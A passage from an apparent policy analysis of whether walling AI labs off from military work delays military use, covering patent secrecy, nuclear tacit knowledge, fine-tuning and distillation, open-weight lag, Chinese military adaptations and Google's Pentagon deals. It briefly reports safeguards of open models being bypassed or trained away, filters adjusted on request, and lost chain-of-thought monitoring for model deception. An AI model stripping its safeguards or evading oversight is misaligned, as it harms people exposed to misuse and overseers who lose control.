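Howell and colleagues warn that their 11.4-point estimate has a wide range of uncertainty. They also track companies rather than technologies, so a later contract may be for a different product. They can only study companies that wanted to sell to the military, so their result shows what happens when a buyer lowers a barrier for willing sellers, which is not quite the reverse of a seller raising one.

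Still, the result implies that ordinary procurement keeps a fair amount of commercial technology away from the military even when no company refuses to sell. The economists think open competitions work partly because companies bring the Air Force ideas it didn't know about. Frontier AI companies can't rely on the military not knowing about their models, because the Pentagon already asks for them by name.

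### Knowledge that stays with the designers

Patent secrecy holds back written knowledge. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined what happens when a country gets the written knowledge without the experts. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argue that building a nuclear bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which is not written down. If every country stopped designing and making bombs for about two generations, that knowledge could die out, and a later generation with the old blueprints would have to reinvent much of the work.

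Their first evidence is that the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, badly underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff was about 3,000. The physics was largely known at the start, and much of the extra work was engineering, such as casting explosives, purifying metals, and designing a gun light enough for a bomber.

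Mackenzie and Spinardi's second source is a set of interviews with nearly 50 current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said that even the best computer programs only approximate a real explosion, and that learning to judge the results takes years of work beside experienced colleagues. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi put the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen.

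Their third source is the history of countries that tried to copy a bomb, retold in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), which reprints the original article. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description and diagram of the bomb the United States would drop on Nagasaki. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support, but copying it took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, said his team had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

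Britain had more help, because over 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and wrote down what they remembered in a working manual. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. The blocks of explosive also shrank unevenly as they cooled, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Britain tested its bomb in 1952, five years after starting.

Pakistan reportedly received a tested design from China and still needed several years to master it. Iraq bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and computer programs from Western companies, but it had no bomb by 1991, after about 15 years of work. The sociologists attribute much of this to a shortage of skilled people, although Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981.

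### How much of the delay came from missing skills?

The weakest point in this argument is that most of these countries had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. The countries also differed in urgency and money, and other parts of the British government were slow to release skilled staff to the bomb project. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal, lists processing plants, money and a test site, as well as scientists, among the things a country needs for a bomb. The four and five years are therefore upper limits on the delay that missing skills caused.

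The interviews may also be biased. When they took place, many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and stressing the limits of computer models helped their case. But the minority who favored a ban thought that tacit knowledge mattered too.

Bomb programs can also draw on skills from other fields. Engineers in civilian nuclear power learn to handle plutonium and predict how neutrons behave, and makers of anti-tank weapons learn to shape explosions. Later programs also knew that a bomb was possible and which designs had worked. The hydrogen bomb fits the theory less well. Four countries followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb, and three of them did it faster than the United States had.

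Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, once argued that a small group with stolen plutonium could build a crude bomb using kitchen mixing bowls and commercial explosives. He later signed a more cautious analysis, which held that such a group would need people with practical experience in several fields. No one is known to have tried. If Taylor's first view was right, the long nuclear weapons programs show how hard it is to build a dependable arsenal, but a single crude weapon might take much less skill.

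It is therefore doubtful that nuclear weapons could be forgotten. More recently, *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) relies less on forgetting and treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons program, along with its materials and institutions. The claim that matters for separation is that even first-rate physicists with a complete description of a bomb had to learn much of the craft themselves before they could build one that worked. This claim is more modest and has better support.

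These transfers were between weapons programs, but the lesson should also hold for civilian knowledge that an army wants, because the kind of knowledge involved made the transfers difficult. A wall slows a military user more when few people have the necessary skill and they teach it in person, provided those people stay on the civilian side. Draper's guidance engineers instead left MIT with their contracts. A wall may also slow the spread of AI less, because a copied model can run without its developers, although fitting it into a weapon may still take specialists.

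### The range of delays

None of these studies measures how long a military waited because a civilian developer refused to help, but they give some limits on what an institutional wall might achieve.

| Barrier | Who was kept out | Delay or reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Patent secrecy, applications from 1940 | Civilian inventors and buyers | About 2.5 extra years before the patent; fewer citations from patents filed 3 to 4 years later |
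| Patent secrecy with permission to share | OSRD contractors and military suppliers | No detectable reduction in follow-on invention |
| A bomb design without most of its designers | Soviet Union and Britain | At most 4 to 5 years |
| Ordinary Air Force procurement | Small companies that wanted to sell | About 11 fewer in 100 with a later defense contract |

Delays range from none, when the military or its suppliers have permission to use the technology, to about five years, when they have the plans but lack the people. The longer delays all depended on conditions that a private company can't create alone. The Patent Office could threaten inventors with prison, and the Soviet Union couldn't hire the staff of Los Alamos. The Pentagon can hire engineers and buy from a competitor, so a single AI company's refusal would probably delay it by much less than five years.

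## How do AI capabilities cross an organizational boundary?

The Navy needed Draper's engineers for each new guidance system, and a finished system was of little use outside the missile it steered.

Most of the cost and skill of making a general-purpose AI model goes into training, which produces a file of model weights. Copying that file costs almost nothing, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. The same file also has many uses. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes a Chinese model that is good at coding, financial analysis, 3D design and software security. An army could use it to look for weaknesses in enemy computers even if its developer, Moonshot, had never done any military work.

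A military that gets a copy of one model but not its successors will fall behind the frontier within months. A boundary that fails to stop one model could therefore still limit access to later ones.

### Running the same model on a classified network

The simplest way to transfer a model is to copy its weights, and the software that runs them, onto a government's own secure computers, as in OpenAI's arrangement with Los Alamos. If the company keeps its weights secret, it has to agree to the transfer. The government has to supply the computers and people with clearances to run them. The company's researchers don't have to know what users ask the model.

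Moving military work to a separate organization would do very little to limit the spread of capabilities if the parent company licensed its model weights to that organization. The separate staff would handle installation and support, but soldiers would have the parent company's model. To keep capabilities from spreading through the weights, the company would have to withhold them and protect them from theft.

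### Adapting a model with further training

A general model's training may include too little material on military subjects. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that Chinese researchers who studied Llama, the model family that Meta publishes, found that its training data was too general and included too little Chinese text. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of specialized examples, can fill such gaps.

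Many of these researchers used a cheap form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Each layer of a model consists largely of a grid of numbers, or matrix, W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B × A

If the matrix W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. If B has 5,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 5,000 columns, training adjusts only 80,000 numbers, about 0.3 percent as many. The model keeps its general abilities, and B and A hold the military specialization.

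Fine-tuning a model requires either access to its weights or a developer that offers fine-tuning as a service. The military has to provide the training examples. A separate organization could keep those examples and the adapted model away from frontier researchers, but it would still start with all of the general model's capabilities.

### An integrator's product

An integrator such as Palantir supplies what a model lacks on its own, including maps, sensor feeds and screens on which an officer can approve a target. The developer has to license the model, and the integrator's engineers do the weapons work. China has similar firms, such as Landship Information Technology, which fits AI systems into military vehicles, including those of the state arms maker Norinco, according to a Reuters investigation that The Jerusalem Post carried in October 2025.

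This arrangement reduces contact between the developer's researchers and soldiers, but the model still reaches the weapon system. The developer can restrict use in its license, but it relies on the integrator to find out what soldiers do with the product.

### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users no longer need the developer's cooperation. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that other organizations can host and modify the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that users can also remove a released model's safeguards.

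The developer can still attach a license, as Meta did with Llama. Its terms prohibit use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications", as OODA Loop quotes them, but Chinese military researchers adapted Llama anyway. Separating military staff from civilian staff at Meta would not have prevented this; only withholding the weights would have.

### Training a new model on another's outputs

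A laboratory can copy part of a closed model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, the laboratory asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, cites a review of more than 80 papers and patents and reports that researchers in China did this with OpenAI and Anthropic models. According to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), distillation is appealing because it produces a small, specialized model that runs locally and needs less computing power than a frontier model.

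AI capabilities can spread to weapons without anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic knowingly helping, if the companies sell access to customers they can't fully identify. Their best defenses are checking customers and limiting suspicious use, because separating military and civilian teams inside the company would have no effect on those sales.

Distillation has limits, because the new model learns mainly from the questions its makers thought to ask. The size of its contribution to Chinese AI is disputed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, attributes much of China's "apparent progress" to capabilities extracted from American models. But the committees were arguing for tighter restrictions, and Chinese developers also have skilled researchers and their own methods.

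### Published methods and staff who change jobs

LoRA is a published civilian method. Cheung describes several others that appear in Chinese military papers. One improves a model by training it on pairs of better and worse answers. Another, quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Anyone with enough technical skill can use such methods after reading about them, so a company could keep them from militaries only by keeping them secret.

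Researchers who change jobs bring tacit knowledge, such as how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. Only the researcher and the new employer have to agree to the move, and the old employer can do little to stop it, especially in California, where the law voids most noncompete agreements. Separation can speed up this transfer. For example, Draper Laboratory took its engineers along when it left MIT. These researchers matter most to an organization that wants to train its own models, and much less to one that already has a copy of a good model.

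### What adaptation costs compared with training

Computing power gives a common measure for training and adapting a model. A standard rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations is:

Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the weights that the model uses, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. In one military example, Chinese researchers built the chatbot ChatBIT from Llama and fine-tuned it on 100,000 military dialogues, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*.

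Suppose a laboratory repeats that work with Qwen3-235B, a stronger open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in July 2025. It has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. If the dialogues average 1,000 tokens and the training covers each one three times, the total is 300 million tokens:

6 × 22 billion × 300 million ≈ 4 × 10^19 operations

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates how much computation was used to train many AI models. It calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The dollar amounts below assume a chip rents for $2.50 an hour and does 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations in that time.

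| Job | Operations | Multiple of the adaptation | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt Qwen3-235B with 100,000 dialogues | 4 × 10^19 | 1 | About $70 |
| Train Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10^24 | 120,000 | About $9 million |
| Train GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 million | About $120 million |
| Train Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 13 million | About $900 million |

The $70 is a minimum because Qwen3-235B is too big for one chip, small jobs use chips inefficiently, and a laboratory would need many attempts to get a good result. But even a thousand attempts at that price would cost $70,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of training the original model.

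Staff numbers are harder to compare. The Decoder reports that six researchers from three institutions wrote the ChatBIT paper, although others may have helped. Papers on frontier models commonly list hundreds of contributors.

The table omits most of what both kinds of developer spend. A frontier company also pays for salaries, data and experiments that never become products. A military laboratory has to collect and check its examples. If that cost $5 per dialogue, 100,000 dialogues would cost $500,000, about 7,000 times the $70 for computing. The laboratory also needs secure computers, staff with clearances, tests under realistic conditions, and engineers to connect the model to sensors and weapons, so the weapon can still be expensive even if the model is cheap to adapt.

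A model may need no adaptation for some military tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to produce.

The computing needed to train a competitive model is also falling. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150, and the margins of error overlap. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi took about a tenth as much computing. This fits the pattern that Pilz and colleagues describe.

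### The longest delay a refusal could cause

A military that can't buy a closed model can wait for an open-weight model to match it. The open-weight lag is the time between the day a closed model first reaches some level of performance and the day an open one does. It gives a rough upper limit on the delay that one closed company could cause by refusing to sell:

Delay from refusal ≤ open-weight lag + extra time needed to install and adapt the open model

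If a rival offers a similar closed model sooner, the delay will be shorter.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a single performance index. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open model appeared in the next month, so by December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

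The American figure may be more relevant to the Pentagon. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the Republican chairmen of two House committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. If the Pentagon avoids them too, the models it can fall back on are about six months behind the frontier.

Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI's general index combines many benchmarks, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of it limited to cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses cyber tests that the institute ran itself. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

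| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
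| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Claude Mythos Preview illustrates such a lag. The model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, so in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations that defend software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had similar strengths. In the paper's simulated tests, attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

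The gap may be slightly longer than five months, since Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a cybersecurity score of 160 and Mythos Preview 165. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. In December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June and the Kimi weights from November, so the lag was again about five months.

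In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), Uren argued that progress in open models had overtaken the debate about restricting one closed model. He was right that the restriction could not last, but the delay was still useful. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A company that refuses military work might gain a similar number of months, but the extra time would do little good unless someone used it, for example to agree on rules for the weapons.

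### Why the lag for military users may be longer

Public benchmark scores can make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Open models trail by about twice as much on private benchmarks as on public ones, perhaps because some developers tune their models to the public questions.

The measured lag of open models also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind when Meta released it on July 23, 2024. OpenAI had released GPT-4o exactly 71 days earlier, on May 13. SemiAnalysis, which averages a different set of benchmarks, finds that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, a lag of seven months.

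Open models may also do worse at real work than one would expect from their benchmark scores. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own operations, such as writing short research reports and building data tools. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks, while the open models struggled even with those. Military work adds secret sensor data, unreliable network connections and enemies who try to deceive the system, which ordinary benchmarks seldom cover.

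Model size is another obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 3 terabytes, which requires 38 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. That many chips could fit in a command center but not in a drone.

Open and closed models both need secure computers, testing and integration before a military can use them. Using an open model therefore adds delay only if it takes more work than the closed model would, either because it needs more of these preparations or because the military has already built its systems around the closed model.

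The lag between open and closed models can also overstate how long a closed company's refusal to supply its model delays military use. The refusal would cause no delay for a task that last year's open models already do well. ChatBIT's makers started from a version of Llama that was more than a year old, so they evidently did not need a frontier model. Anyone with a model's open weights can also train away refusals that might hinder military use.

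### Research papers, purchase notices and fielded systems

The best-documented military use of open-weight models is in China, but most of the evidence concerns research. A heading in Cheung's article calls Llama-based models "deployed", but the text below it describes studies and simulations.

ChatBIT answers questions about military subjects and helps analyze public information. Its makers reported that it outperformed Vicuna-13B, another chatbot adapted from Llama. Vicuna was a weak point of comparison by 2024, because it came from the same early generation of models. The ChatBIT paper did not say whether anyone had put the system into service, according to OODA Loop.

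Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC tested Llama 2 for a use closer to weapons. In simulated air combat, it chose the general settings for jamming an enemy's radar, and a second program made the rapid adjustments. This raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31 percent. Norinco researchers explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated troops in training exercises.

After 2024, Chinese models became prominent in the records. The Reuters investigation in The Jerusalem Post found a dozen military tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Beihang University filed a patent application for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms respond to small, slow aircraft. Xi'an Technological University said its DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take human planners 48 hours, but Reuters could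 not verify this.

Purchase notices show what the Chinese military wants, and some name specific AI models. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training range that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes an October 2024 notice seeking Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network, where staff could adapt them. Other uses in the records, such as writing medical notes, are unrelated to weapons.

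*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that the Chinese military is divided over DeepSeek, with some powerful institutions supporting its deployment and others doubting its usefulness.

Norinco's P60 is the closest to a finished system in these accounts. Norinco unveiled it in February 2025 as a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can provide combat support autonomously at 50 kilometers per hour. DeepSeek had released R1, its best-known model, just the month before, so engineers probably added the model to a vehicle they had already designed. Combat support is also not necessarily a weapons use. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents had been built, and IANS notes that the House committees did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek. Chinese secrecy could hide such an operation, but the public evidence includes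 only experiments, purchases and demonstrations.

It is also unclear how much the Chinese developers helped. The Llama projects violated Meta's stated terms, but with Chinese models, the military could have downloaded the weights, asked the developer for support, or both. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services. The House committees found that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

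## What became of Google's attempts to keep its AI research out of military work?

Google first promised to keep AI research away from the military when it bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders reportedly made this a condition of the sale. Google later left one military AI program under pressure from its staff, and adopted and then dropped a pledge not to build weapons. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, the family of models DeepMind now develops, on its classified networks for any lawful purpose.

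### The terms of the DeepMind sale

Google paid about $500 million for DeepMind, and Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* reported at the time that the deal required an ethics board. A condition on military use became public later. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and ran DeepMind, told the journalist Steven Levy in a January 2015 interview, now in WIRED's archive, that the terms of sale barred the use of DeepMind's technology in military and intelligence work.

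Google has never published the contract, so outsiders don't know its exact wording, how long the condition was meant to last, or what would happen if Google broke it. The condition probably existed in writing. An interviewer later told Hassabis that he had signed a contract barring military use and asked whether he had compromised. Hassabis denied compromising but did not dispute the contract. Alex Turner, a research scientist who quit DeepMind over the 2026 agreement, quotes the exchange in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026).

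The condition had no obvious enforcer. DeepMind became a subsidiary of Google, and a subsidiary can hardly sue its parent. The founders who had negotiated the terms became Google employees. The ethics board might have enforced the condition, but DeepMind would not say who sat on it. The Guardian asked repeatedly and got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the board had convened and that its discussions were confidential. In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 described a separate agreement that gave the board control over any artificial general intelligence DeepMind might build. That agreement would have done little to prevent the sale of an ordinary image or language model.

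For nine years DeepMind kept its own management within Google, although some of its research went into general products. From 2018, Google Cloud sold speech software built on DeepMind's WaveNet model. According to Turner, Hassabis wanted more distance and tried to move DeepMind into a separate structure under a semi-independent board, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, to form Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Before the merger, Google could have honored the 2014 condition by keeping DeepMind's work out of military contracts. Honoring it afterward would have meant keeping Gemini, Google's main AI product, out of those contracts, and Google did not do so. There is no public sign that Google formally canceled the condition or that anyone at DeepMind tried to enforce it in court. *Demis Hassabis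 on the new coming age*, a commentary on Turner's resignation, calls the outcome "a cautionary tale".

### Project Maven without Google

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The Pentagon wanted software that would pick out vehicles, buildings and people in the video. Google joined that September as a subcontractor. Fortune (2026) describes the video analysis as part of "targeting workflows", which makes it a weapons use.

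About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, and several resigned. In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019, so the Pentagon had nine months to find replacements.

The Pentagon found several other companies to work on Maven. The Intercept reported in March 2019 that Anduril, then a new company, was already working on it, and Business Insider reported that December that Palantir had taken over Google's role. Amazon and Microsoft also worked on the program. Google did not withdraw completely. Google executive Kent Walker told staff in an email, described by The Intercept, that the company taking over would use Google's basic cloud computing for some of the work. TensorFlow, the machine learning software that Google had helped the Pentagon use, was free for anyone to download.

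If Palantir started work on Maven only in December 2019, the gap after Google's contract ended was nine months. The gap was probably shorter, because Palantir may have started well before the press found out and other contractors were working on Maven throughout. The share of Google's work that moved to other contractors is hard to calculate because no public contract matches Google's part. It is likely nearly all of it, since the Pentagon kept and expanded the program.

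Maven soon expanded beyond drone video. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts satellite images, radar and other sensor data on one map, where officers can nominate and approve targets. In February 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command told Bloomberg that Maven's software had helped find targets for more than 85 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. Google's contract had been worth $9 million to $15 million, depending on the source. Palantir's contract for the system had a ceiling of $480 million in May 2024 and almost $1.3 billion a year later.

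Leaving Maven had a longer effect on Google's relationship with the Pentagon. Fortune writes that the revolt made Google wary of any defense work. In March 2026 The New York Times reported, in an article Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials still hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped the 2018 contract and might drop another.

### The weapons pledge, 2018 to 2025

Within a week of telling staff about Maven, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" and surveillance that violated international norms. In the same document, Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

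The weapons clause depended on the purpose of what Google built, and a cloud server or a general language model has many purposes. Google could therefore sell either to an army without clearly violating the clause, even if the army used it to choose targets.

The pledge did influence one large decision. In October 2018 Google left the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. Microsoft won the contract, Amazon challenged the award in court, and the Pentagon canceled it in 2021. Google was one of four companies that won places on the replacement contract in December 2022, more than two years before it changed its principles.

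Google removed the weapons and surveillance prohibitions on February 4, 2025, in an announcement Hassabis co-wrote. The pledge had lasted six years and eight months and had probably kept Google's engineers from building software specifically for weapons. But Palantir and Anduril were glad to do such work, and Google already offered its general products for sale to the Pentagon.

### How a Gemini model reaches a classified network

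Google DeepMind trains the Gemini models. Google Cloud runs the finished models on its computers and sells access to them. Its subsidiary Google Public Sector sells a version called Gemini for Government to American government customers. Salcedo (2026), in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*, reports that the Pentagon added two Gemini for Government models, 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash, to its AI portal on April 27, 2026.

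A DeepMind researcher who makes Gemini better at planning or reading images therefore improves what the Pentagon can buy. The researcher doesn't need a security clearance and may never meet a military customer or hear about a particular contract. Researchers and sales staff work in separate parts of the company, but the laboratory passes the model to the sales arm as part of normal business.

On the day the Pentagon added those models, Google amended an existing contract to extend Gemini to classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The Information first reported the agreement. Google never announced it internally, and Turner learned of it late at night from a group chat.

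The full contract is classified, but the reported terms are specific:

- The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", as The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports.
- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.
- Both sides agree that without "appropriate human oversight and control", the system "should not" power autonomous weapons or watch the American public on a large scale. The autonomous weapons part includes target selection.
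- Google gets no right to veto lawful operational decisions, a term that Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* also describes.

Turner reads "should not" as a statement of intent that does not bind the Pentagon. Like Anthropic's terms, even a binding version would have let an officer approve targets the model suggested. The public parts of the contract also don't seem to define "appropriate", and Google could not overrule the Pentagon's reading of the word.

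Google did turn down one military project that year. It had been among the successful entrants in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, but withdrew on February 11. Bloomberg reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of resources. The reviewers knew the intended use because the contest was for a weapons technology, but under the classified agreement, Google may never learn if Gemini is used in a similar way. Google's withdrawal probably didn't keep the technology from the Pentagon, since other successful entrants remained.

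### What "API access" means

Managers reassured DeepMind staff that Google was only "providing API access to our commercial models". An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. The requests normally go to Google's data centers, where the company can scan them for misuse and cut off a customer.

Turner replies that a classified network can't work this way, because a commander planning a mission would not send secret details to Google's computers. He guesses that Google installs servers inside a government facility, with no connection back to the company, and that military software on the closed network sends its requests to those servers. The managers' phrase would then be accurate, but Google would see none of the requests. Turner doesn't claim inside knowledge of the setup, but his guess fits the isolation rules for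 secret networks and the disconnected computing equipment that Google already sells to the Pentagon.

If Google provides Gemini through an API on sealed servers, the Pentagon can use the model but can't copy its weights, retrain it or pass it to another contractor. That would protect Google's property and limit Gemini's spread to other organizations, but it would not limit what the model does for soldiers who already have it. Google has also agreed to help change the filters that might have made the model refuse their requests.

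Turner thinks isolation also reduces safety. DeepMind's safety plans rely partly on people reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of deception. DeepMind's specialists can't do this on a closed network, and Turner doubts that the military will by default have its own trained people to do it. He doesn't want Google's engineers to read military secrets, but if he is right, keeping DeepMind's researchers away from military work also removes the people most likely to notice when the model misbehaves.

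### The case for the agreement

Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies that provide AI for national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, Washington Examiner, 2026). The day after the amendment, Walker, by then president of global affairs, defended the contract to employees (Miller, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, 2026). OpenAI and xAI already had similar agreements, so the Pentagon would still have had other frontier models if Google alone had refused.

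Hassabis gave his fullest defense in Time's April 2025 interview about the 2014 contract, where he was defending the new principles a year before the classified agreement. He argued that Google needed to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win. He insisted that Google's principles had not changed, because the fundamental test had always been whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. He said Google would also continue to respect international law and human rights.

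Turner rightly objects that a company can't delete a prohibition and also say that nothing has changed. His second objection, which is more important for the classified agreement, is that Google can't weigh the benefits of a use against its harms if the customer doesn't reveal the use.

The argument about democracies is harder to dismiss. Someone who accepts it has a reason to supply the American military, perhaps even with targeting software. Turner answers that Google could have helped with some uses and refused others. He had written a 25-page proposal for this, which would have required human control over each use of force, barred the use of AI to build files on people from bulk data, and created a seven-member review body under Google's chief scientist. Turner sent it to Hassabis on April 1, and Hassabis directed him to two senior policy staff. Their subordinates told him a response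 would take months, and Google signed less than four weeks later.

Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted on restrictions, so Google probably had to choose between the agreement it signed and no classified agreement. Turner thinks Google should have walked away, and that showing independence early might have let it form a common front with OpenAI and Anthropic. Three companies refusing together could have delayed the Pentagon longer than one could alone, but OpenAI probably would not have joined, since it signed its own agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline.

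Hassabis had also lost faith in formal safeguards. In *The Infinity Machine*, a book about him and DeepMind, he says that even a safety oversight board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch". He preferred to earn the trust of Google's leaders and have a say in their decisions. Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure as a board, and also has company shares and friendships to lose. The agreement partly supports Turner's view, because its known terms include no binding limit on weapons. Hassabis may have privately prevented something worse, but outsiders can't check that.

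### Letters, resignations and a union

In late February 2026, before the agreement, about 250 employees signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind itself had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In March, Dean joined other AI researchers in a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported that the Google signatures added to the Pentagon's doubts about the company, so the protests may have slowed the negotiations by a few weeks, though Turner, who recruited several of the signers, has an interest in believing that they did.

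The day before news of the agreement broke, more than 560 employees published a letter to Pichai, and the number of signers later passed 600. At least 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly. The employees argued that the only way for Google to guarantee that its AI would do no such harm was to refuse all classified work. Their demand was broader than Turner's, and he signed with reservations, but they recognized that Google can't supervise a model on a network it can't see.

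Google yielded to its employees' protest letter in 2018 but not in 2026. The later letter had fewer signatures, even though the workforce had more than doubled. Refusing military work had also become riskier. In 2018 Google gave up a small contract, but by the time of the 2026 letter the government had just tried to punish a competitor. Employees also had less practical control. Maven needed engineers to adapt software to drone video, and they could decline. Gemini was already finished, and the people who trained it don't install it on government networks.

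Few people resigned over the agreement. In June, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a director was leaving over the company's military contracts. Turner names him as René Mayrhofer, who worked on Android security. Turner, who also left over the agreement, knew of no others who had done so by July. Dean left in August to found a company, but there is no public evidence that he did so because of the agreement.

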